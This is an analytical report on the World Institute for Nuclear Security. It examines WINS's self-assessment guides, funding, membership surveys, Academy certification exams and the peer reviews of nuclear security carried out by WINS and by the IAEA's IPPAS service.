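Each guide contains a questionnaire that sites can use to rate themselves on a maturity scale. In the early guides, the scale ran from "Ineffective" to "World Class". The current edition of WINS's *Nuclear Security Culture* uses a five-level scale.

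The 2016 edition of the same guide, *Nuclear Security Culture*, shows how this works. The full text is on the website of Matthew Bunn, a Harvard professor who reviewed it. The guide draws partly on a workshop that Harvard held in August 2015. It defines security culture as the beliefs, understandings and practices that people bring to security at work. In a strong culture, staff believe the threats are real, report anything odd without hesitating and own up to their mistakes. Staff in a weak culture resent the security measures and look for ways around them.

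Most of the guide describes good practice for a site to compare itself with. Senior managers, for instance, should follow the same security rules as junior staff, walk around the site to see how people work, listen to what they say and correct what is wrong. They should also spend enough on security and explain the threat to staff regularly. One appendix contains a survey of employees' attitudes, and another contains the five-level scale.

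Suppose the managers of a research reactor think highly of their security culture because they have a written policy and tour the site every month. They then survey the staff, and half the technicians say they have seen a manager let a visitor in without a badge check. Based on the policy alone, the managers might place the site near the top of the scale, but the technicians' answers suggest a much lower rating and show which habit to change first.

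The method's weakness is that each site assesses itself. A strict manager may choose level two where a complacent one would choose level four, so the levels are not useful for comparing sites. Sites don't have to show the result to anyone outside, and the managers who most need the exercise may never run it. WINS also sells confidential reviews by outside experts, but it completed only one in 2024.

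Some of the guide's advice is for governments, though WINS cannot order them to follow it. WINS recommends that regulators require each site director to draw up a program for improving security culture and report on its progress. It also recommends a database of security incidents and their causes, perhaps modeled on INPO's work in safety.

The guides cover what sites and regulators can do, which is only part of nuclear security. NTI (2021) matched WINS's publications to the recommendations in NTI's 2020 Nuclear Security Index, a ranking of countries. It found five guides that would help with insider threats and security culture. It found no publications that would help with reducing stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium or strengthening support for the IAEA, both of which are mainly decisions for governments.

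Members can download the guides, and a few are open to everyone, including the World Nuclear Transport Institute's *Nuclear Transport Security* (2021), which WINS co-wrote. Because its membership is so large, WINS has to assume that an attacker might read any of the guides, so they cover only management and method.

### Talking without exchanging secrets

Members can be a little more open in conversation than in print. Under WINS's published code of conduct, they must treat sensitive information from its events as private, pass it on only with the consent of whoever shared it, and use it only for its intended purpose. A member who shares something sensitive should say which parts need protection and for how long, who may see them, and how to handle them. Members also may not use each other's contact details for marketing.

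The code cannot override national secrecy laws, so people mostly discuss how they manage security. A security manager might explain that the site's guards and its reactor operators had never rehearsed an alarm together, and describe how they now do it. Others can then check whether their own sites have the same problem, without learning how long the first site's guards take to arrive or which door they use.

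WINS enforces the code by excluding people who break it, which is a light penalty because membership is free. National law and a person's standing among colleagues probably deter leaks better. WINS checks applicants' credentials in two stages, but its members include students as well as people who run guard forces. A speaker at a large webinar cannot know everyone listening and would be wise to say only what would be safe to publish.

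The Cyber Nuclear Forum is a smaller group, which allows more candor. It brings together computer security experts from nuclear facilities and related organizations to exchange information and practices. NTI ran it for five years from 2019, then handed it to WINS, according to WINS's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Just over 30 experts met in Amsterdam in autumn 2025. They discussed suppliers, insiders, artificial intelligence and the lessons of giving maintenance staff remote access to a plant's systems, and they toured a Dutch research reactor. The forum is the WINS activity most like the peer groups that nuclear operators have in safety.

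Computer security is also better suited to this kind of exchange than fencing is. Many sites buy similar equipment and software, so a flaw that one site finds may exist at others, as with a faulty valve.

### Learning from the war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave WINS a different kind of threat to consider. Russian forces occupied the Chornobyl site and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Much of the usual nuclear security planning assumes terrorists, thieves or disloyal employees, and no site's guards could be expected to hold off an army.

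WINS interviewed Ukrainian officials and nuclear workers for *Voices of Ukraine*, whose second volume it launched in Washington in July 2024 with Norwegian support. The book includes accounts of captivity and cruelty under the occupation. WINS launched a Ukrainian translation in Kyiv in March 2025. That May, it held a two-day Ukrainian-language course there on managing the security of radioactive sources, the small quantities of strongly radioactive material that hospitals and industry use.

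WINS has also tried to share the lessons with other countries. In May 2025, people from Ukraine, Iraq, Libya, Colombia and elsewhere met in Vienna for an exercise on protecting radioactive sources during war or violent unrest. They discussed how to prepare staff to work during a conflict and how to guard against insider threats at such times. In spring 2026, WINS signed an agreement to exchange knowledge with the Ukrainian Nuclear Society, which represents more than 3,000 specialists, according to Vindobona's *Cyber Security and Crisis Management*. It signed another with the atomic energy board of Rwanda, which is planning its first power reactors.

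These interviews resemble INPO's accident reports more than WINS's ordinary guides do, because they start from particular events and the people who lived through them. The interviews are possible partly because the attackers already know what happened, so the defenders reveal less by describing it. A site has more reason to keep quiet after an ordinary break-in.

### Is it an operators' organization?

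WINS would be operator-led if operators had founded it, controlled its board, paid for it or made up most of its members. Its backers seem to have hoped for something like that, since Arnaudo reported that they expected it to grow into an expanded "association of operators".

Operators joined early. Curtis counted almost 200 individual and corporate members after about a year, including the French company Areva, the uranium enricher Urenco and Bruce Power, which runs reactors in Canada. The members also included Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority and a US government laboratory.

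The board began with two members, Curtis from NTI and Nancy Jo Nicholas from INMM. By the end of 2010 it had five, including one from Areva and one from Bruce Power. WINS's *Annual Report 2025* also lists five members. Two of them worked for nuclear companies, Urenco and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. The chair was a retired Canadian ambassador who had once led his country's nuclear industry association, and the other two were a retired Dutch diplomat and a former IAEA official. Industry has real influence on the board, but less than at INPO, whose board is made up of its members' chief executives.

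WINS's first grants came from NTI and the US, Norwegian and Canadian governments, and the British Foreign Office soon added its support. Governments supplied most of the funding from 2011 to 2013, with some voluntary contributions from industry. Governments often pay for particular projects. According to WINS, Norway funded a program on gender equality in 2018, and in 2023 Canada's prime minister announced money for work in Southeast Asia. In 2025 Norway was funding a project in West Africa, and Sweden's radiation safety regulator was funding scholarships for young Ukrainians.

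WINS's funding has grown more slowly than its membership. The figures below are annual budgets for 2009 to 2014 and income for 2024 and 2025. The staff numbers for the last two years count everyone on WINS's published staff lists, including people on leave.

| Year | Members | Countries | Budget or income | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Almost 200 | 45 | €1.00 million | – |
| 2010 | 550 | 52 | €1.86 million | 7 |
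| 2013 | Over 1,775 | 98 | €2.14 million | 9 |
| 2014 | 2,545 | 111 | €2.59 million | 10 |
| 2024 | 9,213 | 166 | €4.05 million | 21 |
| 2025 | 10,406 | 169 | €3.91 million | 17 |

WINS's budget was €2.08 million in 2011 and €2.67 million in 2012, while INPO spends more than 20 times as much. Arnaudo had reported that WINS's backers expected a yearly budget of $6 million to rise to about $8 million within two to five years. The $6 million equals the two founding pledges added together, so it may have been start-up money rather than annual income. Either way, WINS has stayed much smaller than its founders hoped.

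About 91 percent of WINS's income in 2025, or €3,538,269, came from what its accounts call "delivered programme", and another €370,087 came from donations and other sources. (The table in the annual report is headed "2024", but its figures differ from the previous year's and evidently cover 2025.) WINS does not report how much of the larger sum came from governments, companies or people who buy its courses. It pays for an outside audit under US rules on federal grants, which suggests that it still receives American public money.

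WINS has little to fall back on if a funder leaves. It spent €3,782,995 in 2025 and ended the year with about €400,000 in reserves and unrestricted funds, less than six weeks' spending. The money it held for specific projects fell by a third over the year, from €4.13 million to €2.75 million.

The description fits WINS's membership least well. In 2009 Curtis offered free membership for a year and a half, and it has stayed free for individuals ever since. WINS sorts its members into categories that include industry and end users, regulators and their technical advisers, educators, other government bodies, police, international organizations, and vendors and consultants. In 2025 no category accounted for more than 17.0 percent of the 10,406 members, so at most about 1,770 came from industry. The industry category also includes end users of radioactive sources, not only nuclear operators.

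Industry is better represented at WINS's events, where it made up 29 percent of participants in 2025, up from 19 percent the year before. WINS has also started a separate corporate membership for operators, suppliers, insurers and law firms. According to WINS's *Our Members*, companies get discounted training, invitations to a members' forum and the use of a logo that shows regulators and partners their commitment to security. WINS reviews each application for fit with its mission and values but lists no security standard that a company's sites must meet, so the arrangement could attract free riders. But more corporate members would give WINS money that it could spend as it likes.

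WINS is an institute for people who work on security, and governments appear to provide most of its funding. Unlike a club of operators, it can offer the same guides to a hospital physicist in Kenya as to a French utility, and an operator cannot cut off its funding by withholding dues. Government funding has in effect dealt with one part of the free-rider problem, but operators must still pay for better guards and barriers. They may also hesitate to describe recent security failures when regulators are present.

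### Growth in members

WINS had 550 members in 2010 and almost 19 times as many by the end of 2025. Nigeria had the most new members in 2025, with 184, followed by the United Kingdom, the United States, Pakistan and Kenya. Nigeria and Kenya have no nuclear power plants, but both have radioactive sources to protect and an interest in nuclear energy. This spread suggests that free membership reaches people whose employers might never have paid for it.

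The membership total is a less useful measure of how many sites WINS reaches. Early counts mixed organizations with individuals, while the 10,000 members WINS celebrated in 2025 were individuals. Because fifty of them could work at one power plant and none at another, the total cannot show how close WINS has come to Nunn's goal of enrolling every institution that holds dangerous material.

Not all the members are active. WINS's events drew 713 participants in 2025, about half as many as in 2024, when a single online event on artificial intelligence attracted about 700 registrations. The 2025 report also lists 1,898 downloads of publications, fewer than one for every five members. WINS budgeted about €3,400 per member for 2010 but spent only about €360 per member in 2025. If all members used its services equally, €360 each would pay for little more than a newsletter, a library and the occasional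 webinar.

### What the surveys can show

WINS's strongest claim to have changed security practice comes from its yearly survey of members. In 2010, 84.5 percent of respondents agreed that they had modified their approach to security because of WINS. The share rose to 90.6 percent in 2013 and 91.8 percent in 2014. In the foreword to its six-year review, WINS gave the 2014 figure as "over 92% of our members" rather than 91.8 percent of respondents.

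The two statements are quite different, because most members may not have answered. WINS didn't give the number of respondents for those years, though it said that participation was rising. It has published approximate numbers more recently. Nearly 800 people answered the 2024 survey, or about 9 percent of members, and about 650 answered in 2025, or about 6 percent. WINS sent out the 2024 survey through its newsletter, so only people who still opened the newsletter saw it, and those who replied probably liked WINS more than average. Even if all 650 respondents in 2025 had improved something at work, the survey would not show whether the other 94 percent of members had.

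The question is also very broad. Respondents could truthfully say they had modified their approach to security whether they had rewritten one training slide or reorganized a guard force. A student or a diplomat might truthfully agree without any site being better protected. The survey did not establish what people had changed, whether the change worked, or whether they would have made it anyway after a regulator's visit.

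In recent surveys WINS has reported a different measure, asking members to say on a scale of 1 to 5 whether it has strengthened their competence and professionalism. The average was 4.3 in 2024 and 4.1 in 2025. These are good marks, but they measure what members think of their own competence.

WINS also cites outside checks. Deloitte audits its accounts, and other auditors certify its management and training under international quality standards. A funder has good reason to want these checks, but they cover how WINS runs itself and don't show whether security at nuclear sites has improved.

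Mapanza Welly Sikananu, an official at Zambia's Radiation Protection Authority, said that WINS's guides had directly informed changes to the country's draft regulations on nuclear security. WINS chose the quotation for its own annual report, so it is hardly neutral, but a reader could check the claim by comparing the guides with the drafts. It also suggests that the guides may have a larger effect through regulators than through operators, since regulations can apply to sites that never joined WINS.

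Country rankings are limited evidence of whether WINS is effective. In its latest Nuclear Security Index, published in September 2026, NTI (2026) found slow or stalled progress on basic security practices in most countries with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material. Measures against insiders were weak or absent, and most countries' requirements for computer security were outdated, incomplete or untested. These results are disappointing because WINS has spent years on both subjects, but they don't show that it failed, since security might have been worse without it.

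The largest changes in the index had causes that WINS could do nothing about. The United States' score fell more than any country's ever had between editions, mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had lost some of its independence. Russia's fell mostly because it had suspended international cooperation and produced more weapons-usable material. Changes this large would hide any effect that a good workshop for security managers had on the scores.

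Comparing countries would not solve the problem either. WINS has members in 169 countries, and the few without members are likely to differ in other ways. If a country's score on the NTI index rose after it adopted rules based on a WINS guide, the cause might be the IAEA, a foreign aid program or a new government. NTI also helped to found WINS, so its index is not an entirely independent measure.

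Better evidence would have to come from sites. A regulator could offer a WINS workshop to half of its sites this year and the other half next year, and compare how the two groups did in inspections or exercises before the second group attended. The regulator could publish the average difference without naming a site. WINS cannot easily do this alone, because it has promised not to acquire sensitive information such as these results.

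### The six questions

| Question | WINS |
|---|---|
| Who must join? | Nobody. Individual membership is free and open to regulators, educators, police and students as well as operators. |
| Who inspects? | Sites assess themselves with WINS's questionnaires. Outside experts review a site only if it hires WINS to arrange this. |
| Who sees the result? | The site, which decides whether to show anyone else. |
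| What follows a bad result? | Nothing that WINS can impose. It can exclude a member for breaching the code of conduct, but not for poor security. |
| Who pays? | Largely governments, with foundations, companies and customers for its courses and reviews. |
| What evidence shows an effect? | Favorable surveys of a small share of members, and some specific accounts such as Zambia's. |

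## The WINS Academy: certifying people who manage security

WINS leaves sites to assess themselves, but it examines individuals through the WINS Academy, which it opened in March 2014. The Academy teaches security management online and gives a professional title to anyone who passes a supervised examination. The questions cover general principles and methods, so WINS can test security managers without learning anything about their sites.

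### Why WINS turned to certification

WINS says it created the Academy because people who work in nuclear safety often need a certificate, but people who manage security generally had not needed one. A retired army officer or a promoted engineer might take charge of protecting a reactor, and outsiders would have no common qualification by which to judge them.

Governments had paid for a lot of nuclear security training, but it varied from place to place. In *Implementation of IAEA INFCIRC/901*, Johnson (2017), who worked for WINS, found that the national and regional training centers set up by states had different aims and teaching methods, and that no internationally accepted standard existed for how they should operate. The IAEA had published guidance on training, but it advises states and does not certify individuals. According to *Promoting Excellence and Demonstrated Competence for Nuclear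 Security Training*, the agency's role prevents it from setting standards for measuring success.

WINS proposed at an industry summit in Seoul in March 2012 that nuclear security management become a recognized, regulated profession. Over the next two years, it studied what training people needed, listed the skills a security manager should have, and tried out its materials at workshops in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States helped establish the Academy, along with some companies and foundations.

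Enrollment grew more slowly than WINS had hoped. In March 2015, WINS was aiming for 1,000 participants by the end of the year. A government statement from spring 2016 reported 560, and WINS's *Certified Nuclear Security Professional (CNSP) Career Report* (2018) still reported only "900+".

### How to earn a title

A candidate starts by choosing a module. The Foundation Module covers the basics, and WINS offers eight specialized modules:

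- security program management
- governance
- regulation
- incident management
- transport
- cybersecurity
- radioactive sources
- security for scientists, technicians and engineers

None of them has any entry requirements. WINS's *Why Certify?* estimates about 40 hours of study, which learners do at their own pace.

The module on program management, for example, has four units and covers international agreements, the state's job of identifying threats, the regulator's work and the operator's duties over the life of a site. According to WINS's *Nuclear Security Programme Management*, the full package costs €900 and includes the online course, a textbook and the examination. Learners have six months to finish. They can buy the examination alone for €300, though WINS advises against this for anyone who has not studied the module.

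Pearson VUE, a commercial testing company, runs the exams at its test centers or online under remote supervision. The exam described in WINS's *Foundation Module* has 45 multiple-choice questions and lasts 45 minutes, with an extra 15 minutes for people whose first language is not English. The pass score is 65 percent, or 30 correct answers if all questions count equally.

Someone who passes the Foundation Module becomes a Certified Nuclear Security fundamentals Professional (CNSfP), and someone who passes any of the specialized modules becomes a Certified Nuclear Security specialised Professional (CNSsP). WINS used to award a single main title, Certified Nuclear Security Professional (CNSP), to people who had passed both the foundation examination and a specialized one. WINS says it has kept the examinations as rigorous as before, but a professional title now takes one pass instead of two,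 and a person can hold the specialized title without taking the foundation examination. WINS credits the change with attracting new learners and bringing back earlier ones.

Both titles last five years, although WINS originally planned on three. Holders can renew by completing another module or a form that WINS calls the Continued Certification Assessment.

### What 45 questions can test

The IAEA's *Building Capacity for Nuclear Security* defines competence as knowledge, skills and attitude. A multiple-choice examination is a reasonable test of knowledge. It can show that a manager doesn't know who writes the design basis threat, or thinks that background checks alone will stop an insider. Managers in Brazil and Finland can also take the same examination, which few national courses can offer.

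The pass score is not very demanding, however. If each question had four possible answers, a candidate who knew 25 of the 45 answers (56 percent) and guessed the rest would get about five guesses right. That would bring the score to 30, which is enough to pass.

Skills are harder to test this way. The examination cannot show whether a manager can direct guards during an attack or persuade a plant director to pay for a better fence. Attitude is harder still, because a candidate can answer that managers should obey the same security rules as everyone else, then go back to work and ignore them. For example, the operators who slept in the control room at Peach Bottom had passed federal licensing examinations.

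The IAEA also distinguishes competence from capability, which includes money, authority and equipment. A well-trained manager may know what is wrong with a site but have no budget to fix it.

WINS also has a conflict of interest. It writes the course, sells it, sets the examination and reports the number of certificates as an achievement, so it has some reason to avoid a test that many people fail. Pearson VUE's supervision helps prevent cheating but doesn't stop WINS from setting easy questions. WINS has test developers review its questions for fairness and reliability, which helps, but a regulator considering whether to rely on the certificate would probably want a say in the pass score.

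### What governments promised

Two government statements support the Academy. Both are information circulars (INFCIRCs), which the IAEA distributes to its members, often at a government's request. Distribution does not make a statement binding or turn it into IAEA policy, though people often describe these two as stronger than they are.

The first dates from the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, where 35 states made a joint statement on strengthening nuclear security. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014) is the circular, numbered INFCIRC/869. NTI's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* counts four commitments and 14 optional actions in it. The states promised to:

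- subscribe to the IAEA's basic principles of nuclear security
- meet the intent of its more detailed recommendations
- keep improving through self-assessment and peer review
- ensure that the people accountable for nuclear security are "demonstrably competent"

Certification is only one of the optional actions, listed as a way to train people, and supporting WINS's guides and training is another. A state could therefore keep its promise through a national course, without sending anyone to WINS.

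In its career report, WINS writes that the statement also committed the 35 states to setting standards for the "selection, training, and certification of staff", but NTI's guide lists no such commitment. The stronger wording may come from a separate pledge by industry leaders, who met at about the same time.

The second statement, INFCIRC/901, came out of the 2016 summit in Washington and deals directly with the Academy. In the IAEA's *Communication dated 1 December 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016), 12 states promise to use advocacy, help with peer review, contributions or other means to support the Academy's efforts to expand certification. They also promise to encourage cooperation between the Academy and two IAEA networks, one of training centers and one of universities. None promises to require a certificate or to certify a particular number of people.

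The 12 states were the six that had helped to establish the Academy and Thailand, Mexico, Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Hungary and Finland. France, Japan and South Korea, which all have large nuclear industries, had joined the 2014 statement but were not among the 12. Governments evidently found it easier to agree that managers should be competent than to support one institute's way of proving their competence.

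### Who wants the certificate?

The statements helped WINS raise money for the Academy, but they do not show whether employers value its certificates. WINS's figures for 2025 give some idea. It awarded 343 scholarships, and learners or their employers bought 96 full packages. A scholarship includes the online course, the textbook and the examination, so the two groups probably overlap little. WINS and its funders gave away 78 percent of the 439 complete packages.

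The other figures overlap with these. WINS reports 546 scheduled examinations and 326 certifications for 2025. Many of the examinations must have come with the 439 packages. The rest could include retakes, examinations bought separately, and examinations for learners who started in 2024.

The 326 certifications equal 60 percent of the 546 scheduled examinations, but this is not a pass rate because some candidates miss their examination. A certification also does not always mean a newly qualified person. The Academy's alumni network grew from 1,228 to 1,457 during the year, a gain of 229, which is 97 fewer than the number of certifications. Some people probably earned a second certificate or renewed an old one, and others may not have joined the network.

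Employers bought at most 96 full packages, since some buyers must have paid with their own money. At the current price of €900, 96 packages would bring in €86,400, or about 2 percent of WINS's income for 2025. At €500, a price WINS has also listed, they would bring in about 1 percent. Neither sum would pay for many of WINS's staff. These sums leave out classroom courses and partial packages, such as the online course with an examination but no textbook, so employers' total spending on the Academy was somewhat higher.

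Earlier surveys are consistent with this. In 2016 WINS sent three surveys to people it had certified and received 192 responses in all. When asked for their most important reasons for seeking certification, 92 percent of respondents chose improving their professional profile, 57 percent chose the availability of a discount or scholarship, and only 8 percent said their employer required it. Respondents could choose several reasons, so many of those who chose the discount or scholarship may also have wanted the title for their careers.

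Scholarships may hold down sales, because a company has little reason to pay €900 if its security manager can apply for a free place. Low sales therefore do not prove that employers would refuse to pay. WINS could test this by reserving scholarships for people whose employers cannot afford the fee and seeing whether richer companies start buying. It already lets companies buy modules in bulk for their staff.

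The scholarships also affect who earns the certificate. WINS has reported that 79 percent of Academy participants come from developing countries. Many of these countries have radioactive sources to protect but no power reactors. A scholarship may do more good there than at a French or American power plant with a large training department, but it does less to persuade those plants that they need certified managers.

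### Two aims for 2020

In its six-year review, WINS listed ten changes in nuclear security that it wanted to help bring about by 2020, two of them about certification.

WINS wanted regulators to increasingly make demonstrable competence a condition of a license and to require professional certification for the most important security management jobs. That goal was still far off in 2016, when only 8 percent of survey respondents cited an employer's requirement. WINS's current advertising also suggests that such requirements are rare at best. *Why Certify?* promises credibility, recognition at work, higher earning potential and better job prospects, but it does not mention any job for which a regulator requires the certificate, even though that would be a much better reason to get one.

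The Academy's certification has some recognition, though not as a legal requirement. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Ready to elevate your expertise on cybersecurity in the nuclear industry sector?* advertises a WINS course that leads to the CNSsP examination and says that the UK National College for Nuclear endorses the certification. The college trains people for the industry but does not regulate it. Regulators' staff have also taken the Academy's courses. In its career report, WINS quotes the head of the nuclear security division at Canada's regulator, who called the courses a wise investment in her professional development, though her praise does not oblige Canadian operators to hire certified managers.

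The second aim was for the IAEA to promote voluntary certification and to run joint certification programs with training institutes, including WINS. The 2016 statement mentions "joint certification", but this refers to courses that WINS was developing with academics from an IAEA network. WINS's annual report for 2025 covers its certificates and partnerships in some detail but mentions no joint certificate with the IAEA. On this evidence, the aim was probably not met in the form WINS described.

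Neither result is surprising. A government that required the WINS certificate would give one private institute control over who may hold a sensitive job. The examination also covers little national law, which a security manager has to know. The IAEA answers to states that run their own training centers, and some of them might object if it endorsed a competitor's certificate.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by accepting the WINS certificate as one of several ways to show competence. The US regulator does something similar when it accepts INPO's accreditation of training programs. NTI's guide suggests another modest step, that governments publish whether security staff need certification and how many have it. That would also make it easier to judge whether WINS achieved its first aim.

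### A certificate that a job depends on

The WINS certificate lacks features that a reactor operator's license has. In the United States, a person needs a federal license to operate a power reactor's controls without supervision. Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test, in which examiners watch them handle simulated faults and question them about the plant. Training often takes more than a year, and the employer pays for it because the plant cannot run without licensed operators. License holders must keep training and taking tests, and the regulator can revoke the license.

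Security managers can normally do their jobs without a WINS certificate, and their employers lose nothing if they don't have one, so the main reason to study for it is personal ambition. This also limits how hard WINS can make its examination. If it required a year of preparation and a practical test, few people would apply for a title they do not need.

Making the present certificate compulsory would bring in many more candidates, but it would not solve this problem, because a 45-minute test would miss most of what makes a good security manager. A requirement would be more useful if the test included a practical exercise, such as responding to a simulated break-in or finding the faults in a fictional site's security plan. In 2015 WINS hoped that participants would go on to in-person courses with hands-on exercises and role-play. Some of its courses now work this way, but candidates can earn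 either title without attending one.

### Does certification improve security?

Most of the evidence WINS offers comes from the people it certified. In the 2016 surveys, 96 percent reported a better professional reputation, 50 percent reported a significant increase in responsibility, and 13 percent had received a promotion or a raise. These are career benefits, and the surveys included nobody who had failed the examination.

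The career report also gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents who said certification helped them do their jobs more efficiently: 83 percent on one page and 70 percent on another. Neither figure measures whether their sites became harder to attack.

In one of the more concrete accounts, Jafaru Egieya, a scientific officer at Nigeria's atomic energy commission, told his deputy director that he had earned the certificate, and the director put him on a committee drafting a security policy template for the country's nuclear facilities. The certificate seems to have given a trained person more influence. The report does not cover whether the policy improved as a result.

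WINS could get better evidence by staggering its scholarships, as a regulator could with workshops. When it has more suitable applicants than scholarships, it could choose by lottery and offer the others a place a year later. Before the second group starts, both groups could take the same practical exercise, based on a fictional site.

### The six questions

| Question | WINS Academy |
|---|---|
| Who must join? | Nobody has to under either government statement. A few employers have required the certificate. |
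| Who inspects? | Nobody inspects the site. WINS sets an examination for individuals, and Pearson VUE supervises it. |
| Who sees the result? | The candidate and WINS. Successful candidates can show employers a digital badge. |
| What follows a bad result? | The candidate can pay €300 to try again. The site's license is unaffected. |
| Who pays? | Mostly WINS and its funders, through scholarships. Some learners and employers buy their own packages. |
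| What evidence shows an effect? | Surveys and accounts of career benefits from people who passed. They do not measure security at sites. |

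## Peer review of security at nuclear sites

A certificate shows what a security manager knows, but judging how well staff protect a site requires a visit. INPO and WANO made such visits routine in reactor safety. In security, a site can buy a review from WINS, or its government can invite a team from the IAEA. These reviews don't follow a fixed schedule, and most sites probably haven't had either kind.

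### Chalk River, 2012

In September 2012, WINS spent five days reviewing security at Chalk River Laboratories, a nuclear research site in Ontario. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company responsible for the site, had asked for the review. According to WINS, the team interviewed employees from across the organization. It then gave AECL's management a report on how to improve the site's security culture and the way it ran its security program.

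WINS calls the visit both a peer review and a "security culture assessment." The second name is probably more accurate, because WINS describes interviews and does not mention testing alarms or timing guards. By talking to technicians as well as directors, a team can learn whether staff report odd behavior and whether managers follow their own rules, without needing a floor plan.

The report went to AECL's management. In its six-year review, WINS gave no findings and mentioned no changes at the site. An IAEA team reviewed Canada's nuclear security three years later, but the IAEA does not list Chalk River among the places the team visited. Outsiders therefore know very little about whether the peer review helped.

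### Hiring WINS

Sites can still pay WINS a commercial fee to review a particular subject, such as security culture or computer security. WINS keeps the review confidential, and the results belong solely to the site. It describes its reviewers as "world-class security experts", but they need not be current staff of other operators. A review by consultants or retired officials could be just as good, but they would not take ideas home to their own plants, as INPO's visitors do.

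Few sites seem to buy the service. WINS completed one review in 2024. Its list of achievements for 2025 includes certifications, new agreements and growth in its LinkedIn followers, but gives no number of reviews.

The fullest public description of the method is WINS's *Methodology for assessing the effectiveness of security arrangements at gamma irradiation facilities* (2024). WINS wrote it with the irradiation industry's trade association, using US government funding, and revised it after a trial review in 2022. Irradiation plants use radioactive cobalt to sterilize products. A thief could misuse the cobalt, so the plants' operators, like reactor operators, have reason to keep their defenses secret.

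Planning starts a few months before the review. The host and a team of one to three experts agree which subjects it will cover, and the host decides whether it needs the regulator's support. The host then sends the experts an organizational chart and other general information that is not classified or very sensitive.

The visit lasts up to two days. The experts meet senior managers, read procedures, walk around the site and interview staff, and they may test some of the equipment. WINS recommends interviewing people at every level so that the host can't put forward only its best employees. The experts then rate the site in seven areas:

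- governance
- physical protection
- response to incidents
- security culture
- computer security
- protection of information
- vetting and supervision of staff

The scale runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Level 3 meets the minimum expectations, and WINS encourages sites to reach level 2. In governance, for example, a site belongs at level 4 or 5 if its executives do not believe it faces any threat. The experts also write recommendations where the site falls short of industry standards, suggestions for smaller improvements, and a list of strengths that others could copy. The host draws up a plan with costs and deadlines, and considers another review within one to two years.

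A complacent manager can inflate a self-assessment more easily than an outside rating. But the host also has a lot of control over an outside review. It can exclude parts of the site, choose experts from a pool it accepts, and make them sign a confidentiality agreement. Afterward, the experts destroy or return any sensitive information, and the host decides who may read the report.

The host decides whether to tell the regulator about a violation. If the experts find that a site may be breaking the rules, WINS expects the site to correct the problem and inform the authorities as appropriate, whereas INPO has committed to making sure that the regulator finds out. A careless company can therefore ignore a bad WINS report, though a conscientious one will act on it.

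### Inviting the IAEA

The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) reviews security at a state's invitation. *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016) explains that the agency created the service in 1995 after a series of nuclear smuggling cases. According to the IAEA, the first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996.

A mission normally brings five to nine experts to a country for two weeks. They compare its practices with the treaty on physical protection, the IAEA's recommendations in INFCIRC/225 and good practice elsewhere. The IAEA's guidelines state that a mission is not a regulatory inspection or an audit. The state can choose among five modules, which cover:

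- its national system of laws, regulators and threat assessment
- security at a nuclear facility
- transport
- radioactive sources and the places that use them
- computer security

Most missions use the first two. At a facility, the experts look at the security plan, the training and vetting of staff, and the measures for detecting, delaying and stopping intruders, so the review covers much more than culture.

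The whole process can take a year and a half from the first planning to the final report. A meeting on the recommendations should follow within a year of the mission, and the next mission three or four years after the first. Many states have not kept to this cycle, since the IAEA counted only 22 follow-up missions among the first 100. Switzerland did invite the experts back. According to the European Nuclear Society's *Successfully Concluded Three IAEA Missions to Europe*, the later team found significant progress on the findings of a 2018 mission.

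The most recent mission, to Pakistan, ended on October 9, 2026. The seven-member team included experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia and two IAEA staff. It reviewed Pakistan's laws and regulations and visited one site, a Karachi reactor that had shut down permanently in 2021. The IAEA announced that Pakistan had a "robust" security regime and that the team had seen it properly applied at the site. The agency did not reveal the team's recommendations. Rediff's *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026) reported all this, but its headline greatly overstated the findings, because the team had inspected a closed power reactor and no weapons.

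Such exaggeration is easy when the public sees only a press release. The IAEA gives IPPAS reports its highest level of confidentiality, and the host state decides whether to release anything. Nilsson and colleagues knew of three countries that had published results about their national systems: the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada.

Canada's government invited an IPPAS team for October 2015 after committing to do so at the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit, according to the country's nuclear regulator (CNSC, 2015). The team covered all five IPPAS modules and visited four sites, including the Bruce nuclear power plant in Ontario. It made three recommendations and 30 suggestions and listed 21 good practices. One recommendation concerned the regulator's own resources and the other two concerned computer security, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada chooses to share IAEA security report*. The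 regulator published the report with some passages removed. Its staff had also prepared a plan for responding to the findings (CNSC, 2016).

The IAEA also sent a safety team to Bruce B, one of the two plants on the Bruce site, for three weeks in late 2015, within a few months of its security review of the site. World Nuclear News' *Bruce B implements OSART recommendations* reports that the operator released the safety team's full report the following May. Four experts later returned for five days to check on progress, which is standard for these safety missions. The public could read all of the safety report but only part of the security report. In most countries, none of the security report would have been public.

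### The proposal for 20 missions a year

Nilsson and colleagues wrote their paper for a group of experts that the Stanley Foundation, a US policy organization, helped to run. Anita Nilsson had earlier directed the IAEA's nuclear security office, so she knew IPPAS well and was not an entirely neutral judge of it. The paper proposes that:

- states invite a mission every four to six years
- reviewers earn an internationally accepted certificate, and countries agree on a process for giving them security clearances
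- states use a common template to publish more of the results, and the IAEA help to share general lessons without naming countries or sites
- governments study how the International Civil Aviation Organization reviews national aviation authorities
- governments look for ways to reward operators with excellent security, such as better insurance terms or tax credits

The IAEA would have to carry out about 20 missions a year. Roughly half would go to countries with nuclear programs, each reviewed every five years. The rest would go to countries with strong radioactive sources, each reviewed every ten years.

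The pace has hardly changed since then. By October 2016 the IAEA had completed 74 missions, an average of 3.6 a year. Pakistan's was the 112th, so the agency added 38 in the next ten years, or 3.8 a year. The gap is too large for the COVID-19 pandemic to explain, although the pandemic must have prevented some visits. Of the first 100 missions, 60 were in Europe and only 11 in Africa.

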